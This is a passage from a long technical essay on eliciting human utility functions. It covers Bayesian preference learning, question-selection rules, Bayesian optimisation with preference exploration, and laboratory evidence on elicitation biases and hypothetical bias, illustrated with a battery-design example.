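If he does make mistakes, the two bounds are no longer certain, and the analyst uses Bayes' rule instead. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose w can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely at first, and λ is again 0.1. For each value of w, the probit rule gives the probability of each of his two answers. Multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each value of w given his answers.

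| w | Chance of first answer | Chance of second answer | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The middle value is the most probable, but the others are still possible because either answer might have been a mistake. More answers would shift the probabilities, and a contradictory answer would only make the posterior less certain.

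The prior can hurt the estimate when there are few answers. Wang and colleagues simulated a person whose utility was x₁ + 2x₂ and who never made errors. A standard fit found the correct ratio between the two weights from 20 comparisons. A Bayesian method whose prior treated the weights as independent still left the ratio uncertain after the same 20, and needed about 100 to estimate it precisely. Comparisons reveal only the ratio, so a prior that spreads its probability over each weight separately makes the ratio harder to learn. Writing the weights as w and 1 − w, as in the colleague's case, avoids the problem by fixing the scale.

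### Linear and Gaussian-process utilities

Machine-learning researchers call an additive function like the colleague's a linear utility. It has few unknowns, so an algorithm can learn it from few answers. But it can't represent the manager's interaction between lifetime and cost, or a lifetime beyond which extra years stop mattering, unless the analyst builds these into the scores.

The usual alternative is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. The analyst chooses a correlation between the utilities of two outcomes that falls as the outcomes get further apart, and the program estimates from the data how quickly it falls for each attribute. If the manager prefers 10 years at $140 to 15 years at $200, the estimated utility of the first battery rises, as does that of 10 years at $145, while that of 6 years at $105 hardly changes. The model gives a mean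 utility and a standard deviation for any battery. The probit model of the answers makes the exact posterior hard to compute, so Lin and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution centred on its peak.

A Gaussian process doesn't require Keeney's independence conditions or any particular formula. It can handle attributes with an ideal value in the middle. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, and a drug whose concentration in the blood should stay near a target.

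The same freedom is a problem for battery life, because the model allows utility to fall as battery life increases. Wang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 15 comparisons between outcomes whose two attributes always added up to 10. The true utility always rose when one attribute improved and the other stayed the same, but the fitted utility fell in places. Every comparison traded one attribute against the other, so the data contained no direct evidence about improving one alone.

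### Choosing the next question

The best question to ask depends on how the answer will be used. If the analyst only wanted to learn w, the best next question for the colleague would be whether he prefers A or C, the two extreme designs, because his answer would give the most information about whether w is high or low. But the company wants a good battery, and A and C both look worse than B.

The rule proposed by Lin and colleagues chooses the pair of outcomes y₁ and y₂ that maximises

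E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))],

the expected utility of whichever outcome the person likes better. The expectation runs over the posterior, so each candidate utility function counts in proportion to its probability. With the three values of w in the table above, the company's designs give these results:

| Question | Expected utility of the better option |
|---|---|
| A or B | 0.67 |
| B or C | 0.66 |
| B or D | 0.63 |
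| A or C | 0.61 |

The rule picks the question "A or B?", though "B or C?" scores almost as high. "B or D?" scores no higher than B alone, because B dominates D and the answer is therefore already known. The best questions compare a strong candidate with an option that might plausibly beat it.

Lin and colleagues justify the rule using the value of a question, meaning how much better the analyst's eventual recommendation will be, on average, for having asked it. Each of a question's two possible answers would lead the analyst to a recommendation. Asking the person to choose directly between those two recommendations would be at least as valuable as asking the original question. So the best question is always a choice between two things worth recommending, and when answers contain no errors, the pair that maximises the formula is also the most valuable question. With errors, that pair's value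 is at most about 0.43λ below that of the best error-free question.

This proof covers only the next question. The rule ignores the possibility that a question that seems poor now might lead to a very good one later. But the rule is quick to compute, which matters while someone is waiting at the screen. According to Lin and colleagues, more thorough calculations take several minutes per question.

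### Alternating questions with experiments

So far the outcomes have been given, but usually the company also has to find out which batteries it can make. It controls design variables such as electrode thickness, and learns the resulting lifetime and cost only through slow tests. Bayesian optimisation methods address this kind of problem by fitting a statistical model to the tests done so far and using it to choose the next one. Lin and colleagues extend these methods to cases where nobody has written down the utility function, and call the result Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration.

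They use an outcome model to predict a battery's lifetime and cost from its design, and a utility model to predict the person's preferences from lifetime and cost. Earlier methods often used a single model to predict preferences directly from designs. Keeping the two models separate lets the program learn about batteries from tests whose results nobody has compared, and about preferences from comparisons between batteries that nobody has built.

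The company first tests a batch of designs, and the program fits the outcome model to the results. The manager then answers a short series of paired comparisons. To choose each pair, the program draws one plausible version of the outcome model, works out which lifetimes and costs that version allows, and finds the best pair among them by the rule above. It updates the utility model after each answer and immediately asks the next question. After the session, the program selects a new batch of designs with the highest expected improvement over the best so far, allowing for uncertainty in both models. The company tests these, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the manager sees the outcomes of all the tested designs and picks one herself.

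The batteries in the questions are therefore mostly hypothetical, but the program is designed to keep them feasible. Once the outcome model has some data, the questions would rarely include impossible batteries like the 15-year one at $100.

Choosing designs by expected improvement means averaging g over uncertain outcomes, but the manager has only compared definite ones, so g may misrepresent the manager's attitude to risk. Such an error could waste some tests, but the harm is limited here because the manager makes the final choice after seeing the results. The error would matter much more if lifetimes varied from one battery to the next and the program chose the design on its own.

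### Simulated decision-makers

Lin and colleagues tested the method on eight combinations of outcome and utility functions. The outcome functions included a model of vehicle crash safety and a model of car cabin design with nine outcomes. The utility functions included weighted sums, piecewise-linear functions and products that acted as soft constraints. A simulated decision-maker compared the utilities of the two options in each question and chose the worse one 10% of the time.

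The main trials began with 16 or 32 tested designs and went through three rounds, each with 25 comparisons followed by a batch of 8 or 16 new designs. Lin and colleagues ran each trial 30 times. On the four problems in their main comparison, their question rule led to better designs than every other method except a search that had the true utility function from the start. Asking about any combination of outcomes, feasible or not, usually led to worse designs. Making all 75 comparisons in one session after the first batch gave final results statistically indistinguishable from those of three sessions of 25, so a busy manager could answer all the questions at once.

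They took the 10% error rate and the number of questions from five pilots in which data scientists and engineers at Meta compared outcomes with four to nine attributes. Average response times ranged from 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison, so 75 comparisons would take about 10 to 16 minutes. The error rate is harder to interpret because nobody knows a real person's true utility, so an "error" can only be an answer that conflicts with the person's other answers or with a model fitted to them.

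A flat 10% error rate is also unrealistic, as Wang and colleagues object, because people make more mistakes when the options are close. Lin and colleagues also tested the probit rule, setting the noise so that the simulated person erred 10% of the time on pairs from the top tenth of designs. One version of their question rule then led to wrong answers 20% of the time on one problem and 18% on another, compared with 8% and 7% for a method that compared designs already tested. The question rule led to more errors because it put two good options side by side, but it still did as well as the alternatives or better.

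These trials are decent evidence that the method finds good designs with few questions if the person has a utility function. They can't test whether real people have one, because every simulated person is a utility function with noise added. The simulated answers depend on exactly the attributes on the screen, the fiftieth is as reliable as the first, and the preferences behind them never change in response to what turns out to be possible. The trials also can't show whether people treat hypothetical batteries like real ones, because the simulated answers come from the same formula either way.

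### The Instagram studies

Lin, Obeng and Bakshy (2020), in *Preference Learning for Real-World Multi-Objective Decision Making*, had earlier put such questions to a real engineer on a team that tunes a recommender system at Instagram. The team tests many settings on users at once, measures several metrics for each, and has to decide which to launch when none is best on every metric.

The first study used four past experiments, each with 32 to 64 randomly chosen settings and five metrics. One machine-learning engineer, who often made launch decisions, saw two sets of results side by side, with the mean and confidence interval for each metric, and said which was better. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one comparison at a time, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the missing answer. A linear utility and a Gaussian process each predicted about 90% of the answers correctly.

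The engineer remarked that many of the pairs offered two bad outcomes that nobody would have to choose between in practice, so this excellent-sounding result may not show that a weighted sum is all anyone needs.

The second study therefore used better options. The researchers fitted an outcome model to the four experiments and a utility model to the engineer's first answers. They then repeatedly drew a plausible version of each model, generated many random settings, and kept the setting with the highest score. This gave 50 near-optimal outcomes per experiment, and the engineer made 119 comparisons among them. Accuracy fell to 82% for the linear model and 87% for the Gaussian process. The difference is about six answers out of 119, which is weak evidence that the engineer's utility was nonlinear.

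Lin and colleagues' results give some further support for curvature. When they fitted both models to the random pairs, the models ranked outcomes almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean the same order throughout). The flexible model had learned something close to a straight line. When they fitted the models to the near-optimal pairs, the correlation was 0.80.

The results were more striking when the researchers trained a model on one set of pairs and tested it on the other. Models trained on random pairs did only slightly better than chance on near-optimal pairs, while models trained on near-optimal pairs did significantly better than chance on random ones. In the second case, the Gaussian process also beat the linear model. The same kind of model, fitted to the same engineer's answers, could therefore look very good or nearly useless depending on which pairs the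 researchers used to test it.

The colleague's additive utility suggests why. Suppose his true weight is 0.5, the analyst has fitted 0.7, and the batteries are paired at random, with each score equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In half of the pairs, one battery is better on both attributes, so any positive weights predict his choice. In many of the others, one battery's advantage is so much larger than the other's that a rough weight is enough. The fitted function predicts his choice in 88% of all the pairs.

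Suppose the feasible batteries lie on the curve u₁² + u₂² = 1. His favourite is in the middle, where both scores are about 0.71, but the fitted weight puts it at 0.92 on lifetime and 0.39 on cost. For any pair from the stretch of curve around his real favourite, with lifetime scores between 0.50 and 0.87, the fitted function ranks the longer-lived battery higher. If the batteries are spread evenly along that stretch, this is right exactly half the time. The random pairs barely tested for this error in w.

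Dominance is rarer with five metrics than with two, so it can't be the whole explanation. The way the researchers chose the second set of pairs probably contributed too. They kept outcomes that scored highly under the utility model from the first study, which left that model little basis for telling them apart. Either way, 90% accuracy on random pairs is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the choices the team actually has to make.

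Even the better figures measure agreement with more answers of the same kind. The engineer launched nothing based on those answers, and the studies did not compare the fitted utility with later launch decisions.

### Changes to the method in 2025

Later work has mainly addressed two weaknesses. A flexible model can assign higher utility to less of a good thing, and the comparisons used to train it may include outcomes that nobody can achieve.

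Wang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) replace the Gaussian process with eight small neural networks. Every weight in the networks is positive, which guarantees that raising any attribute never lowers the utility. The networks start from different random settings and learn from the same comparisons, and the disagreement among them measures uncertainty. On six simulated problems, they predicted 86% to 96% of preferences correctly, compared with 82% to 92% for the Gaussian process. The largest gap was on the car cabin problem, with 96% against 84%. These accuracies come from randomly selected pairs, which the Instagram studies give reason to distrust, but the networks also led to better designs. When the simulated utility was linear, a plain linear model did slightly better than the networks.

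When Wang and colleagues removed the positive-weight constraint, the networks still beat the Gaussian process, so part of the improvement must come from something else. The constraint also assumes that utility moves in only one direction as each attribute increases, so an analyst who included operating temperature would first have to redefine it, for instance as distance from the ideal temperature.

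Another fix improves the designs and leaves the utility model unchanged. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* notes that a search guided by a learned utility may settle on a design that a nearby one dominates, as B dominates D. It keeps the same rule for choosing questions, but after each new design it adds a local search of up to ten small steps in directions that should improve every objective at once. In simulations on six problems, with 20 runs each, this produced designs that were closer to the Pareto set and gave the simulated users higher utility than those from the two-stage method.

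Each extra step needs up to two extra tests. A version that used predicted directions instead of new measurements was mostly no better than the original method. For a battery company, twenty more tests after each new design could be too many. The simulated users also always preferred a dominating design, so moving to one was certain to please them. This assumption is safe only if the list of attributes is complete, which it wasn't in the case of the fire-resistant casing.

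Researchers disagree about whether to ask people about hypothetical outcomes. Wang and colleagues ask only about outcomes that have already been observed, because people may be disappointed to learn that an option they chose doesn't exist. This restriction made the Gaussian-process method perform worse in their simulations, but the simulations couldn't show its benefit because simulated people don't get disappointed. Huber and colleagues take a middle position for problems where calculating outcomes takes little computation. They allow questions about untested designs, as long as the outcomes are achievable.

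Because some doubt about the utility function always remains, Huber and colleagues' program ends by offering a short menu of designs instead of one recommendation. It chooses the menu that maximizes the expected utility of whichever design on it the person prefers. For a menu of two, this is the same formula as the question rule. For the colleague with three possible weights, B alone has an expected utility of 0.63, and adding either A or C raises this by about 0.03, provided he then picks the one he prefers. A more cautious analyst could instead choose the design that does best under the least favourable plausible utility function. With a menu, the colleague makes the final choice among a few real designs, so if he passes over B, the company learns this before it has built anything.

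## Laboratory tests of question wording, stated odds and unknown odds

A simulated decision-maker computes every answer from one utility function, so questions that are equivalent in theory always get equivalent answers. Psychologists and economists have put such equivalent questions to real people for decades, and the answers often differ in a consistent direction. If the manager's answer depends on whether the analyst asks her to choose, name a price or state a probability, the analyst has to decide which answer to use for scoring batteries.

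### Certainty equivalents and probability equivalents

The manager has already said that 8 years for sure is as good as an even chance of 5 or 15. If the analyst later asks what chance of getting 15 rather than 5 would make the gamble as good as 8 years for sure, the manager should say one half.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this check in four experiments, covering gains, losses and both orders of asking, and found serious inconsistencies in all four. They based each follow-up question on the person's own earlier answer, so they knew the consistent reply without knowing anyone's utility function. Even a person who treats a probability of one half as if it were 0.4 should pass, since the same gamble appears both times.

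In its summary of this work, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt et al., 2007) reports that probability equivalents systematically give higher utilities than certainty equivalents. It also cites a study by Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80. Designs B and C differ by only 0.02 on the manager's scale, so an error a tenth the size of that 0.32 range could change the company's choice.

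Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation is that people change their reference point. Suppose the utility of 8 years really is 0.5. With 8 years fixed in front of her, the manager starts to think of it as something she already has, so the gamble now offers her a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 0.5. If losses count double for her, she is indifferent when

p × 0.5 = 2 × (1 − p) × 0.5,

which makes p two thirds. The analyst then records a utility of 0.67 instead of 0.5. When the sure lifetime keeps changing during the questions, she has less reason to treat it as hers. Hershey and Schoemaker also considered random error, which can bias a utility curve but not in the pattern they saw. They tried five other explanations, including anchoring and regret, and none could account for the results alone.

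The gap doesn't always appear. *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* (2015) found that the two methods gave similar results for a decision with several attributes and no money at stake. That decision resembles the battery problem more than a bet on cash does, but this is a single experiment.

### Choosing, matching and pricing

In a matching question, the person fills in a number that makes two options equally good. For example, the analyst might ask the manager what price would make a 10-year battery as good as design C, which lasts 15 years and costs $200. Her utility function implies a price of about $145. Design B lasts 10 years and costs $140, so she should choose it over C.

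*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) compared choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when matching, a pattern called the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the comparison to other kinds of answer. Judgements of how strongly people preferred an option behaved like choices, cash equivalents behaved like matching, and rating scales fell in between.

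This matters for the switch from standard gambles to paired comparisons, because certainty equivalents and standard gambles are both forms of matching, while preference-learning programs mostly ask for choices. If lifetime is the attribute the manager cares about most, a program that learns from her choices will probably give it more weight than an analyst with a matching questionnaire would. Both resulting models could fit her answers well, so the disagreement could go unnoticed.

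Asking people to price bets instead of choosing between them can reverse their preference. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes an experiment with two bets of similar average value, an 8/9 chance of $4 and a 1/9 chance of $40. 71% of the subjects chose the $4 bet, but 67% set a higher minimum selling price for the $40 bet. At least 38% must therefore have chosen the $4 bet and put a higher price on the $40 bet.

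Tversky explains this by compatibility, meaning that an attribute gets more weight when its units match those of the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the $40 counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. Replacing the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners removed nearly half of the reversals. Reversals also occurred without risk, as compatibility predicts. Given pairs such as $1,600 in one year or $2,500 in five, people chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

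In three experiments, Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared ratings of gambles' attractiveness with the prices people would pay for them. The order of preference changed with the answer format, but the results did not fit the theory that only the weights shift. They fitted better with the idea that people process the information differently when they rate and when they price. This gives analysts reason to doubt that they can correct for the answer format just by estimating the change in weights and undoing it.

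Designers of automated systems face the same problem when they design the screen where people answer. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested six formats with 360 people judging text summaries and image colours. They recommend having people rank several options at once and show how far apart the options are, because ratings of single options drift and paired comparisons give little information. But a more informative format can still favour particular attributes.

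### Attribute ranges and split attributes

When the longest available battery life fell from 15 years to 8, the manager's constants had to change from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.46 each. If she had kept 0.6 and 0.3, a battery lasting 8 years at $200 would score 0.6 and one lasting 5 years at $100 would score 0.3, though she likes the two equally. In 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber tested whether people make this kind of adjustment and found that they adjust too little.

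The way an analyst divides up the list of attributes can also distort the weights. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that an attribute gets more total weight when the analyst splits it into parts. In an extreme case, the manager gives every item on the list the same weight, so lifetime and cost get half each. If the analyst replaces cost with purchase, shipping and disposal costs, those three together get three quarters, although the manager cares about money no more than before.

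Both errors are hard to spot with one questionnaire, because her answers may be consistent with one another. To detect them, the analyst would have to repeat the exercise with a different range or a different list.

### Asking the same question again

Answers can disagree for reasons other than wording. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they described each patient by five attributes, including years of life gained, years on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the left-right position of the patients and the order of the attributes shuffled. Of 82 recruits, 52 answered enough questions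 to be included in the analysis.

Nearly all participants made the same choice on three of the repeated pairs, and individuals stuck to their answers more than 99% of the time. On the other three pairs, which divided people, participants departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Across all six pairs, 47 of the 52 participants changed an answer at least once.

Slips of the mouse explain little of this instability. A pop-up window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because the unusual answers took longer on average (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). The number of differing attributes also made no clear difference, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five, as the hard pairs did. Instability was greater when the two patients were close in overall priority, judging by weights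 that Boerstler and colleagues estimated for each participant.

That is roughly what the probit rule predicts, and it supports treating contradictory answers as noise. But the rule also assumes that the underlying utility function stays fixed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for changes in the function itself. They used eight attributes and analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

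Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). People differed greatly, with some relying more and more on the attribute they cared about most and others continuing to shift weight among many attributes. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were stable on both.

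More questions help to average out noise, but if the weights have changed, the average mixes old preferences with new ones. It also isn't clear that the company should want the latest ones. Someone who ends up looking at only one attribute may have worked out what matters, or may be tired, and Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which. Interviews can sometimes help tell these apart. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants who were asked for their reasons changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count, which looks more like reflection than noise.

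Most of this evidence comes from laypeople judging strangers over a couple of weeks. A product manager who has bought batteries for ten years may make more consistent judgments, at least about familiar batteries.

### Probability weighting and its correction

The certainty equivalents and constants in the manager's utility function all came from gambles with stated odds. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, each outcome's utility is multiplied by a decision weight instead of its probability. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman described the pattern with the function

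w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61. If γ were 1, every weight would equal the probability. With 0.61, the probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 get weights of about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.32.

If the manager weights probabilities this way, her statement that 8 years is as good as an even chance of 5 or 15 implies a utility of 0.42 for 8 years instead of 0.5. The utility of 10 years falls from 0.67 to 0.58. The constant for lifetime, which came from a gamble with a probability of 0.6, falls to 0.47, and the constant for cost rises from 0.3 to 0.32. The product term gets the remaining 0.21.

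| Battery | No correction | Only lifetime curve corrected | All answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years, $100 (imaginary) | 0.65 | 0.594 | 0.61 |
| B: 10 years, $140 | 0.62 | 0.565 | 0.54 |
| C: 15 years, $200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Correcting only some of the answers can give a worse ranking than correcting none. An analyst who corrects the lifetime curve but not the constants will rank C above both of the other batteries. Correcting all the answers restores the original order, with a wider gap between B and C.

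Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, correct for loss aversion as well as probability weighting. In their experiment, correcting for both removed the discrepancy between certainty and probability equivalents. The correction for loss aversion could matter for the manager, because the questions behind her constants held the sure battery fixed. If she came to see that battery as already hers, both constants are still too high, and C should be even further behind B.

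The value γ = 0.61 describes people in general and may not describe her. Her answers to the trade-off method, which don't depend on how she weights probabilities, also gave 8 years a utility of 0.5. This suggests she treats an even chance as an even chance. If so, the standard correction would distort a curve that was already right. Bleichrodt and colleagues themselves suggest using corrected utilities when the analyst can't resolve the biases in an interactive session with the client.

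Researchers also disagree about whether probability weighting is the right explanation. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility worked well except near certainty, where it failed for about 40% of subjects, and they strongly rejected prospect theory's probability weighting. If they are right, the main problem is questions that compare a gamble with a sure thing, and adjusting every probability by formula is the wrong correction. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, had already proposed comparing gambles only with other gambles, partly because the utilities from standard methods depended on which probabilities the analyst used.

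*The internal consistency of the standard gamble* tested five adjustments, with different combinations of loss weighting and probability weighting. Only one, which included loss weighting, made the answers more consistent. So the success that Bleichrodt and colleagues report doesn't justify every correction based on prospect theory.

### Certain outcomes and risky ones

The simplest way to avoid distorted probabilities would be to leave them out and ask only about guaranteed batteries. But this yields a value function, which need not be a utility function, and *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* found that the two differed for its subjects. Of five families of curves, an S-shaped one converted value into utility best. Taken at face value, the S shape means that people take risks among poor outcomes and avoid them among good ones.

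But an S-shaped curve would also appear if value and utility were identical and people misweighted probabilities. With the weighting function above, someone who valued an outcome at 0.13 would give it a probability equivalent of 0.05, and someone who valued an outcome at 0.71 would give it 0.90. An analyst who read those answers as utilities would draw a curve that lies below the values at the low end and above them at the high end. The experiment therefore does not show whether risk changed how good the outcomes seemed or only how much weight people gave the probabilities.

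Wakker and Deneffe asked people about both money and years of life. People were more risk-averse about years of life, but their utilities, measured with the trade-off method, were similarly curved for both. The extra caution therefore seems to come from larger departures from expected utility, such as distorted probabilities. An analyst who attributed all of it to the utility curve would make the curve too steep at the bottom.

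### Odds learned from experience

Outside the laboratory, no one tells the manager the odds. She may know about a battery chemistry only from the cells her company has tested.

Suppose one cell in twenty lasts 15 years and the rest last 8. If she reads this in a report and weights probabilities as above, she gives the 5% chance a weight of about 0.13. If she tests ten cells instead, there is a 60% chance that none is long-lived, in which case she may give that possibility no weight. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues made this contrast well known in 2004 with experiments in which some people read the odds and others learned them by sampling. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed that people choose differently in the two conditions. Small samples were the largest source of the difference, but some of it remained when there was practically no sampling error.

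Asking people how likely a rare event is doesn't reliably show how much weight they give it when choosing. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports three laboratory experiments and a field study, which found that people could overestimate how often a rare event happened and still give it too little weight in their choices. Part of the reason was that, after seeing a rare event, people tended to judge it less likely to happen next time but choose as if it were more likely.

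One proposal is that people first judge the probability and then distort it just as they distort stated odds. Barron and Yechiam call it optimistic to extend this proposal to odds learned from experience. If it doesn't hold for those odds, an analyst can't expect to predict the manager's choice by applying the usual weighting function to her estimate of a failure rate. The lifetimes are the same whether she reads about them or observes them, so the natural interpretation is that her event weights change and her utility stays the same.

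### Unknown odds

Sometimes there are no reliable frequencies to read or observe. Tversky recounts Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of two boxes, one with 50 red and 50 green balls and the other with red and green balls in unknown proportions. People typically prefer to bet on the box with known contents, whether they are betting on red or on green.

Savage's theory can't accommodate both choices. If a person prefers the known box for red, the theory implies that they think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown box. If they also prefer the known box for green, they must think the same of green. But every ball is red or green, so the two chances have to add up to 100%.

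The prize is the same in every bet, so no curve for the utility of money can explain the pattern. The usual explanation is that people give less weight to winning when they don't know the odds. Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues developed this idea in a 2011 paper that uses a separate weighting function for each source of uncertainty. L'Haridon and van Dolder point out that such models depend on utility being the same whether or not people know the odds. If people also valued the prize differently when they didn't know the odds, changing the event weights would not be enough to explain their choices.

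Suppose the battery company's manager values an even chance of 5 or 15 years of battery life the same as a guaranteed 8 years when the odds come from records of a hundred thousand cells. When the even odds are an engineer's guess about a new chemistry, she values the gamble at only 7 years. If the analyst assigns a utility of 0.5 to both answers, the manager will have two different utility curves for battery life. If the analyst keeps the first curve, on which 7 years has a utility of 0.375, the second answer implies that the manager gives the better outcome a weight of 0.375 instead of 0.5.

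That discount may not carry over to the next uncertain case. Tversky reports experiments in which people preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on an equally likely chance event when they knew the subject well, but preferred the chance event when they knew little about it. He attributes this to people liking to bet where they feel competent. A battery engineer might therefore prefer betting on the untested chemistry to a lottery with the same odds, while the product manager might prefer the lottery.

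If the company regards her caution as a bias, it can combine her original curve with its best estimate of the odds. She might object that guessed odds deserve extra caution and that the calculation leaves out something she cares about. Her objection is inconsistent with expected utility theory, but the experiments can't show whether she is mistaken.

### Correcting answers or helping people form them

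Tversky took format effects as evidence that people often construct preferences while answering, to resolve conflict and reduce mental strain. The main reply is that many of these effects are systematic. The compatibility hypothesis predicted a new kind of preference reversal before anyone had looked for it, and correcting for probability weighting and loss aversion made two elicitation methods agree in at least one experiment. If an error has a known direction and size, an analyst can correct for it.

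This reply works best for probabilities. Expected utility requires the weight of a 50% chance to be 0.5, so anyone who accepts the theory can identify the error. No comparable standard exists when choices and matching answers disagree, because the theory doesn't fix how many dollars the manager should give up for a year of battery life. The analyst could learn to convert the manager's matching answers into the choices she would make, but the conversion wouldn't show which to use for the decision.

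Practice also changes what people say. Oliveira and Dias, in *The potential learning effect of a MCDA approach on consumer preferences*, surveyed more than 200 people about electric, hybrid and other alternative-fuel vehicles. Participants chose among vehicles, worked through a multiattribute utility exercise, and then chose again. The vehicle rankings implied by their choices changed significantly. Some of this change might have come from practice with the choice questions alone. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed also found that people's preferences developed as they answered. An analyst who averages the earliest and latest answers about an unfamiliar product is therefore probably giving too much weight to answers people gave before they had thought much about it.

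Both views support asking in more than one way and showing people where their answers conflict. These conflicts may not affect the decision. The manager's colleague, whose utility is additive, should choose B for any weight on lifetime between 0.375 and 0.643. If matching questions gave a weight of 0.45 and paired comparisons gave 0.60, the company could build B without deciding which format to trust. If the comparisons gave 0.70, that weight would make C the better choice, and someone would have to show him both batteries and ask which answer he stands by.

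## Experiments comparing hypothetical choices with choices that have consequences

If the company shows the manager's colleague designs B and C and asks which answer he stands by, he is still choosing between two descriptions. He might answer differently if his choice committed the company to an order. Experimenters test for this by giving people the same choice in two versions, one hypothetical and one whose result they or somebody else will receive.

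Hypothetical bias is the difference between the choices people make hypothetically and those they make when the choices have consequences, or between the estimates derived from each. Some researchers use the term only for exaggerated willingness to pay. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define it as a deviation in either direction, which is more useful because people sometimes pay more in reality than they said they would.

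### How experimenters make a choice real

An experimenter can randomly assign some people to a hypothetical choice and others to a real one, or give both to the same people. Using the same people removes differences between individuals, but they may remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. Haghani and colleagues describe work by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, who found a larger difference between hypothetical and real choices when they compared separate groups than when the same people made both, and attributed this to people trying to be consistent. So a small difference in the answers of people who made both choices may understate the true bias.

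Carrying out every choice would be expensive, so the experimenter usually tells people that one of their answers, drawn at random at the end, will be binding. This should work for anyone who obeys the independence axiom, because if they prefer B to C, they should still choose B when there is only a small chance that the answer will count. People who violate independence may not treat the questions separately, so even binding answers are an imperfect standard for judging hypothetical ones.

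To elicit prices, experimenters often use a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. A person states the most they would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the stated amount is at least as high as the drawn price, the person buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. Someone who values the mug at $10 does best to say $10, because if they said $14 they could have to pay $12 for it, and if they said $6 they could miss the chance to buy it for $8.

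### Level, weights and noise

Hypothetical and real answers can differ in level, in relative weights or in noise, and each affects a decision differently. Suppose a customer would really pay up to $130 for a 5-year battery and $10 more for each extra year. Buying design A at $100 would leave him $30 better off, B $40 and C $30, so he buys B.

A shift in level changes how much he says he would pay for any battery. If he adds $40 to every valuation when the money is imaginary, he still prefers B and values a year at $10. The company would build the right battery but sell fewer than it expected.

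Of the three effects, only a change in weights alters how much money the respondent would trade for a longer battery lifetime. If he values an extra year at $16 in the survey, battery C appears to leave him $90 better off and battery B only $70, so the company builds the wrong battery, C.

Noise makes his answers less reliable without changing what he prefers. Battery B is worth $10 more to him than battery A. If he misjudges each battery's value by a random error with a standard deviation of $10, then under the probit rule he picks B 76% of the time. If he pays less attention to imaginary choices and the standard deviation doubles, he picks B only 64% of the time.

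An analyst can mistake a change in noise for a change in weights. A model fitted to paired comparisons measures utility relative to the noise, so doubling the noise halves the coefficients for both lifetime and cost. An analyst who looked only at the lifetime coefficient would think the customer cared half as much about lifetime, even though the ratio of the two coefficients would still be $10 a year. A fair comparison of hypothetical and real choices has to use such ratios, or estimate the difference in noise and correct for it.

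### Gambles with and without payment

Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known comparison of real and hypothetical choices about risk in 2002. They gave people ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safer gamble four times and then switches, and a more cautious person switches later.

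Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20 or more. People became clearly more cautious as the prizes grew when the money was real, but chose much as they had with small prizes when it was imaginary. They apparently did not foresee how careful they would be with large sums at stake.

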